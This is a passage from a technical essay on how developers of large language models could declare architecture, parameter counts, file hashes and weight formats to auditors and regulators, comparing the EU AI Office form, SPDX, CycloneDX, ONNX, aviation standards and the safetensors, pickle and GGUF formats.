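The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers give downstream providers their answers without being asked, but regulators must request theirs, stating the legal basis and purpose and asking only for the items they strictly need. There is no column for outside auditors, who would have to get the answers from the developer under a contract, or from the Commission if it had appointed them to evaluate the model.

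It seems odd that the AI Office doesn't automatically get the hardware and software answers, which anyone running the model would need. The restriction makes more sense if the Commission expected regulators to read about models and customers to run them. It probably isn't a serious obstacle, because the AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work. The AI Office also gets some indication of the hardware from the Form, because a developer that reports how much computation the model uses to produce answers has to describe the test, for example generating 100,000 tokens on 64 NVIDIA A100 chips.

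The Form gives downstream providers only a range for the model's number of parameters, although *Annex XII*, as the European Commission publishes it, lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the things they should receive. In the range from 100 to 500 billion, the largest model could be five times the size of the smallest.

The Form also seems to emphasize training over architecture, since it recommends 400 words for the main steps of training and 20 for the architecture. Its example of an architecture description, "a transformer architecture", applies to almost every large language model.

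### Filling in the Form for a real model

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the open-weight model whose files came up earlier, has an open-source licence, so its developer would probably be exempt from the Form. But its configuration is public, which makes it possible to fill in the main fields and see what they leave out:

- **Model architecture:** "A transformer that reads text tokens in order and predicts the next one."
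- **Design specifications:** "36 layers; vectors of 4,096 numbers; 32 attention heads that share 8 key and value heads, to save memory on long texts; a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens."
- **Total model size:** 8.2 × 10⁹ parameters, or the band from 5 to 15 billion.
- **Model authenticity:** a hash of each weight file.
- **Required hardware:** "A GPU with room for 16.4 GB of weights, plus working memory."
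- **Required software:** "Python, PyTorch, and version 4.51.0 or later of the Transformers library."

The entry for design specifications gives more detail than it may need to. A developer could instead write that it chose a standard transformer of moderate size to balance quality against running costs, and this would arguably still be a general description of the key specifications.

An auditor who received only that vaguer answer couldn't work out the model's dimensions from its size. For a model of this type, the number of parameters is approximately:

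N ≈ 2Vd + L(2d² + 2dk + 3dm)

V is the size of the vocabulary, d is the length of the vectors, L is the number of layers and k is the combined length of the key heads (8 heads of 128 numbers, or 1,024). Each layer also stretches its vectors to a greater length m (12,288 in Qwen3-8B) before shrinking them again. The first term is the number of weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The bracket is the number of weights in one layer.

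For Qwen3-8B, the formula gives 1.24 billion weights for the vocabulary and 6.95 billion for the layers, or 8.19 billion in total. A model with 32 layers and an m of 14,336 would have 8.22 billion. Both developers would write 8.2 × 10⁹ on the Form.

With the generous answer, the auditor could do better, because they would know everything in the formula except m (assuming heads of 128 numbers). Only values of m between about 12,200 and 12,420 would give a total that rounds to 8.2 billion. Engineers tend to choose multiples of 256, and 12,288 is the only one in that range. A downstream provider couldn't do the same calculation, because it doesn't receive the design specifications and knows only that the total is between 5 and 15 billion.

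However, many parts of an architecture don't affect the number of weights. Transformers commonly keep track of word order by rotating some of the vectors inside attention, and a number in the configuration sets how quickly the rotation changes with position. Qwen3-8B uses 1,000,000 and many older models use 10,000, but the parameter count is the same either way. The count also doesn't depend on which function a layer applies between its multiplications, or whether it rescales its vectors before or after attention.

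The Form has no field for the tokenizer, the chat template or the sampling settings, so an auditor couldn't recover those either. These gaps don't matter much for Qwen3-8B, because an auditor can find the files by name. They would matter more for a private model, since an auditor could use the same answers to estimate roughly how large a computer to rent, but not to reconstruct the model.

The authenticity field is probably the most useful part of the Form for an auditor, because a hash lets them check whether a file they received is the one the developer declared. But a developer that offers its model only as an online service can enter the service's web address instead. The developer can later put a different model behind that address, and the declaration would still look correct.

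### Bills of materials

The Form is for people to read. Software companies also exchange machine-readable lists of a product's components, called bills of materials, so that customers can check for known security holes or licence problems. Two formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models.

Version 3.0 of the Linux Foundation's SPDX format added a set of AI fields, which ISO (2026) reproduces in a draft international standard. None of them is for the architecture. The nearest is "typeOfModel", a free-text field whose suggested answers (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning) describe how a model learned rather than what it computes. A developer can list the number of layers under "hyperparameter", which accepts any number of name-and-value pairs, but the developer has to invent the names. One company might write "layers" and another "n_layer", and a program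 could not match the two unless someone had specified that they mean the same thing. Developers describe the hardware and software needed to run the model in a free-text field about how an application uses the model.

All 15 of SPDX's AI-specific fields are optional, but SPDX requires a name, a version, a supplier, a release date, a main purpose and a download location. SPDX's *AI* lists extra rules for conforming to the AI profile, which concern only licences. A developer could therefore produce a valid record for a frontier model without disclosing anything about its architecture. If it chose to report the energy used in training, it would have to give a decimal number and a unit.

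SPDX describes the files in a model release better than it describes the model itself. A developer can list each file, attach a hash to it and record how it relates to the others, so an auditor could use an SPDX record to check that the weights, configuration and tokenizer were all delivered. The hashes are optional, so the auditor should ask for them in the contract.

CycloneDX, which Ecma International first published as a standard in *ECMA-424* (2024), has two fields for a model's architecture. In CycloneDX's sample record for an invented text-to-speech model, these fields contain "transformer" and "audio-instruct-encoder", neither of which would help anyone rebuild the model. The same record has three entries on fairness to different groups of people, each with benefits, harms and a plan to reduce the harms.

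CycloneDX also has an official list of extra properties, the *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, which is much closer to what an auditor needs. It gives standard names to the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the numbers of attention heads and key-value heads, the stretched length m, the vocabulary size and the type of function between multiplications. It also covers the number of bits used to store weights, the tokenizer's type and the full text of the chat template. A developer could enter most of Qwen3-8B's configuration under these names.

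Some important settings have no listed name, including the rotation setting for word order, the length of each attention head, and the number of "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many blocks of weights in a layer. The maintainers acknowledge that they can't list every setting. Developers can put others under a placeholder called "_undefined", followed by a name that should match their own code. If the model is private, the auditor can't look up that code and may get a precise number with a name that only the developer understands.

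Even the standard names aren't reliable yet. The property list puts the vector length under "hyperparameter", but the worked example beneath it uses "parameter". The list calls the fine-tuning method "tune_method", while the example uses "tuning_method". A program that searched for the official names would miss these properties in a record copied from the examples. The mistakes are minor and easy to correct, but an auditor's software would have to allow for them until then.

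The following table shows where a developer could record some facts about Qwen3-8B in each format.

| Fact | EU Form | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a transformer | Architecture description | Free text | "architectureFamily" |
| It has 36 layers | Design specifications, if the developer mentions it | "hyperparameter", under a name the developer chooses | "num_hidden_layers" |
| It has 8.2 billion parameters | Total model size | Free text | "count", written as 8.2B |
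| The rotation setting is 1,000,000 | No dedicated field | "hyperparameter", under a name the developer chooses | "_undefined", under a name the developer chooses |
| The text of the chat template | No dedicated field | As a listed file | "chat_template" |

Neither bill of materials is specific to frontier models, and both are still changing. ISO's current SPDX standard dates from 2021 and is based on version 2.2.1, which predates the AI fields. Its replacement went to a 12-week ballot on 16 March 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute, and ISO lists it as a draft in the enquiry phase. SPDX's developers are already working on version 3.1. They published the first release candidate in January 2026 and warned that features may still change before the final release.

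In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026), who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI fields, describes updates to them that should help companies prepare for the EU AI Act. Because the fields change between versions, an audit contract that asks for "an SPDX record" should name the version. Bennet plans to include examples on auditing in the next candidate, but these are about verifying bills of materials before a purchase. A contract that asks for a CycloneDX record should also name the version, which is 1.7 in the CycloneDX sample record. CycloneDX records must state the format version, but Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes the record's own serial number optional, so the auditor should ask for one to avoid mixing up two declarations.

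### How much detail should a developer declare?

The main argument for short declarations is that an architecture can be a trade secret. The more people receive a description, the more likely it is to reach a competitor. A popular model may have thousands of downstream providers, some of which build models themselves. Giving them 20 words and a size band seems reasonable, since most of them only want to connect the model to a product.

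This argument is weaker for an auditor, who may be the only one, is probably bound by a confidentiality agreement, and may be about to examine the model's internals anyway. A developer that lets someone read activations from every layer gains little by withholding the number of layers. The argument is also weaker for regulators. The AI Act obliges everyone who receives the Form's contents to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure, so giving the AI Office "8.2 billion" but a national authority "5 to 15 billion" looks rather cautious.

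The work involved isn't a strong objection to precise declarations when the design is familiar. Qwen3-8B's whole configuration file is about as long as the 100-word answer that the Form recommends for design specifications, and the company has to write that file anyway. Software can also do some of the copying. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) describes Pitloom, a tool that reads metadata from common model files and generates an SPDX record. A new private architecture would take more effort, because the developer would have to define terms that no standard contains.

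Auditors should be careful with automatically generated declarations, however. If a developer generates one from the wrong weight files and hands over both, the two will still match. The comparison is more useful if the developer commits to the declaration before the auditor chooses what to inspect, or if the auditor compares the declaration with the files on the machines that serve customers.

One reason to make declarations precise is to make models easier to compare. In *Research on Metadata Standards for AI Models*, Qin and Jiang looked at six schemes for describing models, from organisations including Google, IBM, Amazon and OpenAI. They found different names for the same information, too little detail to capture a model's key features, and a heavy reliance on ordinary prose. They also looked up three models on six hosting sites. Five of the sites had identical descriptions of the very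 popular Llama and DeepSeek, but descriptions of the less popular Vicuna varied considerably. Three models is a small sample, as they admit, but the pattern suggests that the sites were copying text more than following a standard. An auditor comparing several companies' models would have to translate between their descriptions by hand.

The stronger reason for precision is that an auditor can catch a mistake in a precise declaration. If the developer declares that Qwen3-8B has 8,190,735,360 parameters, the auditor can add up the sizes of the arrays in its weight files and should get exactly that number. Rounding to 8.2 billion would allow a discrepancy of up to 50 million weights in either direction, enough to hide a small added component. Even an exact count wouldn't reveal retraining, which usually changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so the auditor would need a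 hash to detect it.

A developer can reasonably give customers a short declaration and the auditor a precise one with an exact parameter count, every setting in the configuration file, a definition of each private term, and a hash for every file. The definitions will be the hardest part to write. CycloneDX's property names are the best available starting point for the settings, and either bill of materials could hold the list of files.

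## Describing the architecture so that others can run it

An auditor can identify a model from a precise declaration, but their software also needs instructions for what to calculate. A developer can supply a configuration file that selects code the auditor already has, or a computational graph, which lists the elementary operations and the data passing between them. The developer can also supply a reference implementation, a program written to be clear and correct rather than fast.

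Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, is a convenient example because its design is public and fairly simple. It has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which share 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each.

### One attention layer in each form

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. For one head, the calculation is:

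output = softmax(QKᵀ / √128 + mask) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values. Softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities, converts each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The mask gives later tokens a score of minus infinity, so they have no weight in the average. Before comparing queries with keys, the layer rotates both by an angle that depends on the token's position.

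In the configuration file, all of this comes down to a few settings:

```
"model_type": "llama",
"hidden_size": 4096,
"num_attention_heads": 32,
"num_key_value_heads": 8,
"rope_theta": 500000.0
```

The word "llama" in the configuration file selects a class in Hugging Face's Transformers library. That class's code supplies the operations the file leaves out, including the softmax, the mask and the division by √128.

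The best-known graph format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). Its nodes are operations, its edges are the arrays passing between them, and its "initialisers" hold the weights, as *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains in describing a system for proving that a model really produced a given output. For a text of n tokens, a simplified graph of the same layer would be:

```
q = MatMul(x, Wq)              n × 4096
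k = MatMul(x, Wk)              n × 1024
v = MatMul(x, Wv)              n × 1024
    (split into heads, rotate q and k, repeat k and v 4 times)
s = MatMul(q, Transpose(k))    32 × n × n
s = Add(Mul(s, 0.0884), mask)
p = Softmax(s)
o = MatMul(p, v)               32 × n × 128
y = MatMul(Reshape(o), Wo)     n × 4096
```

Newer versions of ONNX also have a single Attention operator that can replace most of these lines. PyTorch's torch.export produces a similar graph of PyTorch operations. StableHLO, a common language between machine-learning frameworks and compilers, breaks the calculation down further. It has no softmax operation, so the exponentials, the sum and the division appear separately.

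A reference implementation looks more like the formula:

```
def attention(x):
    q = rotate(split(x @ Wq, heads=32))
    k = rotate(split(x @ Wk, heads=8))
    v = split(x @ Wv, heads=8)
    k, v = repeat(k, 4), repeat(v, 4)
    scores = q @ transpose(k) / sqrt(128) + mask
    return join(softmax(scores) @ v) @ Wo
```

Most programmers could follow this, but the auditor also needs the code for "rotate", because it can be done in more than one way. Meta's program rotates neighbouring numbers together, so a head containing (a, b, c, d) has the pairs (a, b) and (c, d). The Transformers library pairs the first half of the head with the second half, which gives (a, c) and (b, d). Both work if the rows of the query and key matrices are in the matching order. An auditor who used Meta's original weights with the Transformers code without reordering those rows would get bad answers and no error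 message.

### Private designs, experts and layer names

If a developer has invented its own kind of attention, an outsider can't run the model from a configuration file alone. A graph may still work if the new method just combines ordinary multiplications and additions in a new way. Otherwise, the developer can define a custom operator. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* explains that ONNX keeps operators in separate namespaces and groups them into versioned "operator sets". A custom operator built from standard ones will run in any engine that supports those, but one defined only by a name and settings needs separate code. Frontier developers write many special GPU programs for speed, so such code could often be needed. A reference implementation can replace these programs with slower standard operations, though its rounding will differ slightly.

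An auditor's tools may not support even all the standard ONNX operators. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), ONNX had 193 operators, and CAISAR, a tool for verifying neural networks, could read only a subset of them from operator set 13. *Jolt Atlas* also supports only a subset. If a contract specifies only "an ONNX file", the auditor could receive one that their tools reject, so the contract should also specify the operator-set version and the permitted operators.

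Configuration files also depend on the version of the library that loads them. Qwen3-8B, for example, won't load in older versions of the Transformers library, which don't contain its model type. That failure is obvious, but if a later version changed how it interpreted a setting, the same file would describe a slightly different model. The declaration should therefore record the exact version the developer used.

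Mixture-of-experts models are awkward to write as graphs because the calculation depends on the input. A small "router" scores the experts for each token, and the layer combines the results from the best few:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is its weight from the router. With 8 experts and 2 chosen per token, a configuration file needs little more than those two numbers, and a reference implementation expresses the routing in a few lines of ordinary code. A graph can run all 8 experts and multiply the 6 unwanted outputs by zero, which gives the right answer but does four times as much expert computation. It can also use conditional operations, which fewer tools support. Some exporters build a graph by running the model once on a sample input, and they may record only the experts used for that sample. PyTorch's torch.export normally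 stops with an error when the program branches on the data, so the developer has to rewrite that part first.

Auditors who study a model's internals also need to locate specific components. In the Transformers library, a tool can attach to a part of the running program by name, such as "model.layers.15.self_attn". In a graph, weights usually keep their names, but the values passing between operations often get automatically generated names. PyTorch's exporter helps by recording which named part of the original program each operation came from. Software that speeds up the graph may also merge several operations. For example, an engine that treats attention as a single operation may never expose p, the table of how much each token attends to the others, so an auditor who wants to examine p needs a version that computes attention in separate steps.

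ONNX is also weak for audits that need gradients. Its developers say they currently focus on what is needed to run a trained model. An auditor whose agreement includes gradients and fine-tuning would probably find PyTorch code easier to use.

| Form | What fixes its meaning | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers configuration | The library's code for that model type, in a particular version | Usual for open-weight language models; the format has no version number of its own |
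| ONNX | The operator-set version recorded in the file | Widely supported; operators lack a formal definition, and a safety profile is in preparation |
| StableHLO | The StableHLO version | Used mainly by compilers; maintainers promise that new software will read files up to five years old |
| torch.export | The PyTorch version | Part of PyTorch; its developers have warned that newer versions may not load saved files |
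| Reference implementation | The program and the libraries it uses | No standard form; some developers publish one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss |

For a private frontier model, the best request is probably a reference implementation in PyTorch, with its configuration file and a list of exact library versions. It can express any design, keeps the layer names, and is readable. It also reveals more of the developer's thinking than a graph would. The auditor still has to check that it gives the same results as the faster code that serves customers.

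The contract would also have to treat the architecture and the weights separately. White and colleagues point out that an architecture is software and weights are data, so a licence written for one may not suit the other.

### Checking the architecture by counting weights

An auditor who has the weight files can test the declared dimensions with arithmetic. The earlier formula for Qwen3-8B was approximate because it left out the small arrays that rescale vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the exact version is:

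N = 2Vd + L(2d² + 2dk + 3dm + 2d) + d

The letters mean the same as before, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096, L = 32, k = 8 × 128 = 1,024 and m = 14,336. The feed-forward block is the part of each layer that stretches and shrinks the vectors. Each layer also rescales its vectors twice, with d learned numbers each time, and the model does so once more at the end.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
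| Vectors for the tokens | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Query and output matrices of attention | 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Key and value matrices | 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 268,435,456 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 5,637,144,576 |
| Rescaling within layers | 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Final rescaling | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Matrix that produces the logits | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
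| Total | | 8,030,261,248 |

The auditor adds up the sizes of the arrays in the files and should get the same total. Some false declarations would fail this test and others would pass:

| False declaration | Number of weights it implies | Does the total expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 layers | 7,812,149,248 | Yes |
| One matrix used for both the token vectors and the logits | 7,504,924,672 | Yes |
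| 32 key-value heads | 8,835,567,616 | Yes |
| 32 key-value heads and an m of 12,288 | 8,030,261,248 | No |
| 64 heads of 64 numbers, sharing 16 key-value heads | 8,030,261,248 | No |
| A rotation setting of 10,000 | 8,030,261,248 | No |

With 32 key-value heads and an m of 12,288, the extra weights in attention exactly offset the ones missing from the feed-forward blocks, so the total doesn't change. The auditor can catch this by comparing the shape of each array, since the declared key matrix would be four times as large as the one in the file. The division into heads and the rotation setting don't affect the total or the shapes, so the auditor has to test them by running the model and comparing the results with reference outputs the developer recorded on its own system.

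An exact weight count can also reveal small differences in design. Applying Llama's formula to Qwen3-8B's dimensions gives 8,190,726,144 weights, which is 9,216 fewer than the model's files contain. The difference arises because each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers has two extra arrays of 128 weights that rescale the queries and keys.

The auditor still needs hashes or reference outputs to catch a substitution. For example, a developer could declare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but deliver the earlier Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions and number of weights but was designed for much shorter texts.

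### Formal standards and their uptake

Standards bodies have already tried to define common formats for neural networks. IEEE 2941-2021 (IEEE, 2021) covers a shared representation of AI models, a coding format and a packaging format. China's national standard GB/T 42382 covers the representation and compression of neural networks, and its first part deals with convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

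There is little evidence that professional model auditors use either standard. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) lists formats for moving models between systems, including TensorFlow Lite, OpenVINO, StableHLO, ONNX and NNEF, but it mentions neither standard.

NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format) comes from the Khronos Group, an industry consortium. An NNEF model consists of a text file that describes the graph and separate raw files for the weights. Each line of the text applies one operation and names the result. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, compared several formats for use in aircraft and chose NNEF, largely because its designers had made a serious effort to specify what each operation means.

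Their example of why this matters is max pooling, an operation in image networks that divides an array into small groups and keeps the largest number in each. If the groups don't fit exactly, the software adds padding that can never be the largest. The training framework Keras adds it only at the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch adds it on all sides. Given the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and groups of two, Keras forms (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, padding), and returns 2, 4, 5. PyTorch forms (padding, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5), and returns 1, 3, 5. Both results have three numbers, so the next layer would accept either. NNEF avoids the problem because the developer has to write out the padding for every edge.

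Gauffriau and colleagues found that NNEF doesn't formally define the order in which operations may run, so they added their own definition based on Petri nets, a mathematical model of processes.

NNEF is precise, but it isn't the usual choice, even among these researchers. Two years after co-writing the 2023 paper, Claire Pagetti was on a team with Valot and colleagues that chose ONNX because it was more widely used. An auditor would probably do the same, since a precise format is of little use if the developer's software can't produce it.

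### A competition that separates the model from the test

Researchers who try to prove properties of neural networks have worked for years with models that other people built. At their annual competition, VNN-COMP, the networks come as ONNX files and the properties to prove come in a separate format called VNN-LIB. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that 8 teams took part, with 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones. The teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers published the final tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for this year's event, with the organisers running every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud service.

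A VNN-LIB query sets conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and a verification tool looks for an input that meets them all. Suppose a network computes y = max(0, 2x − 1). A query might restrict x to values between 0 and 1 and require y to be above 1.5. In that range y can't exceed 1, so the tool would report that it had proved that no such input exists. If it found an input instead, anyone could confirm the result by running the network on it.

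This arrangement would suit an audit because the developer prepares the ONNX file once and the auditor can write new queries without changing it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the separation is deliberate, because it lets researchers test the file people will use instead of a translation of it.

The competition also shows how a shared format can fall short. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and different tools read incompatible variants of it. It couldn't specify whether tools should use exact or rounded arithmetic, so a tool could prove a property under exact arithmetic that didn't hold for the running program. It also allowed only one network per query, so researchers comparing two networks had to merge them into a single file that differed from the files in use.

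VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes these faults and lets a query refer to hidden layers, so an auditor could in principle set conditions on a model's internal values. Queries use their own names for a network's inputs and outputs, so these references keep working if the developer exports the model again. But a query has to refer to a hidden layer by its name in the ONNX file, which a new export could change.

The larger difficulty is that ONNX has no formal semantics, as Roy and colleagues note. Its specification is the project's normative account of what the format means, but it isn't a mathematical definition precise enough to use in proofs. They therefore designed VNN-LIB 2.0 to list what any model format must define and leave the details to each version of ONNX. Tools read the operator-set version from the model file, and should currently stop with an error if a query involves files with different versions.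 Roy and colleagues add that researchers sometimes don't record which versions they used.

An auditor can't rely on ONNX's own software to settle such questions. A file that passes the ONNX checker may still break the specification. According to ONNX's security guidance, the reference implementation isn't yet safe for production use on files from untrusted sources.

Similar methods are unlikely to prove much about a frontier language model soon, because the competition's networks are far smaller and an auditor can't easily express "never helps anyone build a weapon" as limits on a list of numbers. But the same division of labour would work for ordinary tests, which the auditor could keep in one standard format while the developer supplies the model in another.

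*Differential Replication in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests a more drastic way to fit models to auditors' tools. Someone would train a standard model to imitate each private one instead of describing every architecture, and auditors would only need to understand the standard model. This might work for a loan-approval model with a few inputs. An imitation of a language model would be expensive and might not learn a hidden behaviour that rarely appears, and its internal values would differ from the original's.

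### What aviation asks of a model description

Aircraft makers have a problem similar to the auditor's. They train a model on ordinary computers, then have to show regulators that the version in the aircraft behaves the same way. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing joint guidance for this, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It requires a Machine Learning Model Description, containing the architecture and trained weights, which the team that designs the model hands to the team that builds the final software.

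The guidance is late. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

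The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which the training data includes the right answers, and only models that don't change after training. It will also exclude the most safety-critical functions. Frontier language models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning, fall outside this scope. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Valot and colleagues interpret the draft as having two main requirements for the description. It must define every operation and the rules for combining them without ambiguity, and the final software must preserve that meaning. They propose four levels of detail:

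| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, with exact numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is too large; for example, an 8-bit integer that stops at 127 can't hold 127 + 1 |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
| SL3 | Which parts of the processor do each step, and how they round |

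Each level includes the ones above it in the table. ONNX roughly meets SL0, although its definitions sometimes lack critical details. It doesn't reach SL1 because it records number formats without defining what happens when a result doesn't fit the format. A developer that hands over an ONNX graph has therefore specified the mathematics fairly well but not the exact results.

At SL3, an engineer can require exact replication, meaning the final software's outputs must match the trained model's bit for bit. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) set this requirement for a model that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff from 14 flight measurements. They also kept the model's weights separate from the code so that they could retrain the model without changing the program.

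The approximate alternative, from the 2025 paper, allows small differences as long as the model still meets its accuracy targets. An earlier version of the weight estimator had an average error of 0.053, and the designers' limit was 0.07 (on a normalised scale). If no output in the final software changes by more than 0.017, the average error can't rise by more than that, so the model stays within the limit. The team calculated a margin like this for each accuracy measure and used the strictest, which was 0.008.

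They then compared outputs on 4,288 test samples. On an avionics processor, with 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was 0.0000007. With one kind of 16-bit number it was 0.003, which also passed, but with a coarser kind it was 0.02, which failed. The results for a second model are harder to follow, because the paper lists two versions as failing with a difference of 0.01, which is within the margin of 0.015. The table may round the differences down. The paper acknowledges that tests on samples can't rule out a larger difference on another input.

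Even for these small models, the team always had to manually adjust the exported ONNX file to suit the tools that turned it into code. None of the ready-made tools they considered supported the weight estimator's main operation, so they rebuilt that model by hand in other software.

An auditor could use the same approach for a language model by agreeing on how far the logits may differ. If two systems' logits never differ by more than 0.1, and the top token in one system leads the next by 0.3, both systems will rank that token first. If the lead is only 0.05, they may pick different tokens, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. The auditor should therefore compare logits on fixed texts before comparing generated answers.

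*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends requiring exact equality only when replaying the same data through a deterministic process. For most other experiments, it recommends requiring the same general result. For example, processing a question alongside others can change the model's answer even when the engine always picks the most likely token. Someone repeating that experiment should see the answer change, but not necessarily at the same token.

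Better definitions of the operations would help with both exact and approximate comparisons. *TorchLean* (2026) lets researchers define a network once in Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, and use that definition both to run the network and to prove things about it. The paper notes that many failures come from ordinary mistakes, such as wrong array shapes or padding conventions.

A working group called SONNX has been preparing a safety-related profile of ONNX since 2024. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn said the aim was to meet the needs of safety-critical industries without diverging from the main standard. According to Roy and colleagues, the group had not announced a release date as of 2026.

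An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, suggests what the profile might offer. It describes each operator in words, mathematics and examples, then defines it formally and generates C code from a version that a computer has checked against the definition. A developer could cite definitions like these in a declaration instead of writing its own. The project's only complete network so far is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a single layer of Llama.

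## Packaging the weights

A reference implementation defines what the auditor's software should calculate, but the weights usually come in separate, much larger files. Most open-weight developers now use the safetensors format for these files. An auditor should probably ask for it, because its layout is simple enough to check by hand.

### Inside a safetensors file

The file starts with a number, N, which gives the length of the header:

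```
8 bytes     N
N bytes     header: each tensor's name, number type, shape and position
the rest    the weights
```

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows this entry from the header of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019:

```
"h.10.ln_1.weight": {
  "dtype": "F32",
  "shape": [768],
  "data_offsets": [223154176, 223157248]
}
```

The name refers to a rescaling step in layer 10. "F32" means each number takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes, and the shape means there are 768 numbers, so the array should take up 3,072 bytes. The offsets mark where the array starts and ends, and they are 3,072 bytes apart. Software can repeat this check for every array before it loads any weights.

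The number type matters because the same bits can stand for different numbers. Developers often store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but little precision. The bits that mean 1 in BF16 mean 1.875 in FP16, the other common 16-bit format. *Crate safetensors*, the safetensors format's technical documentation on docs.rs, also fixes the byte order and requires arrays to be stored in row order. The row-order rule removes one cause of swapped rows and columns, though the auditor still needs the model code.

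A program can download the header of a hosted file without downloading the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the headers total about 34 kB and the weights 16 GB. A developer that refused to hand over the weights could still give an auditor the headers, which contain far more detail about the architecture than the EU's form asks for. But the auditor couldn't tell from the headers alone whether they came from the real model.

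### Pickle and GGUF

Before safetensors, researchers mostly shared weights in formats based on pickle, Python's built-in way to save objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions that run commands on the computer. An auditor could therefore start a malicious program just by loading the weights. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Hugging Face says it created safetensors because of this risk. Recent versions of PyTorch limit what a pickle file can call by default, but a file that contains only data is easier to trust.

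Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned a security audit of the safetensors library before it became the default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. One flaw was that the library didn't sufficiently check the header against the amount of data, so someone could append other material to a file. The documentation now forbids gaps in the data, and the library's source code on docs.rs includes an error for tensors whose shape, number type and position are inconsistent.

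An auditor also has to check the rest of the package. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-A8W8-FP8 Files* lists a folder that has its weights in safetensors but also contains "training_args.bin", and files with that name are usually pickles. Safetensors protects the auditor's computer, but weights that are safe to load can still contain a backdoor.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an inference engine that Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. Gerganov originally wrote that his main goal was to run a model on a MacBook using 4-bit weights, and that he had no idea whether the program worked correctly (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). The engine is now one of the most common ways to run models on ordinary computers.

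A GGUF file can hold the weights, the model's settings, the tokenizer and the chat template together, so an auditor is less likely to combine files from different models. The specification, which the Linux distribution Debian reproduces in *gguf.md*, aims to put everything needed to load a model into one file. However, it has some gaps that matter for an audit:

- It doesn't require a Llama file to include the rotation setting for word order. If the setting is missing, the software can stop or use a default. Llama 3.1 8B uses 500,000, so an engine that assumed 10,000 would give worse answers without an error message.
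- It warns that the built-in tokenizer may be less accurate than the original, and recommends using the original where possible.
- It has no computational graph yet, so the engine needs its own code for each architecture. The specification describes a graph as a future extension.

GGUF has a field for recording that someone rearranged the weights. One of the field's listed values covers the reordering of Meta's query and key matrices.

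| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can loading it run hidden code? | Yes | No, by design | The weights are only data, but the chat template is a short program |
| Where are the model's settings? | Usually in a separate file | In a separate file | In the same file |
| Where is the tokenizer? | Usually in separate files | In separate files | In the same file |
| Where is the architecture code? | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | In the inference engine |

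Safetensors with separate configuration and tokenizer files seems the better choice for a frontier audit because it works directly with PyTorch. A GGUF copy might also help an auditor with a small computer.

### Comparing the files with the declared architecture

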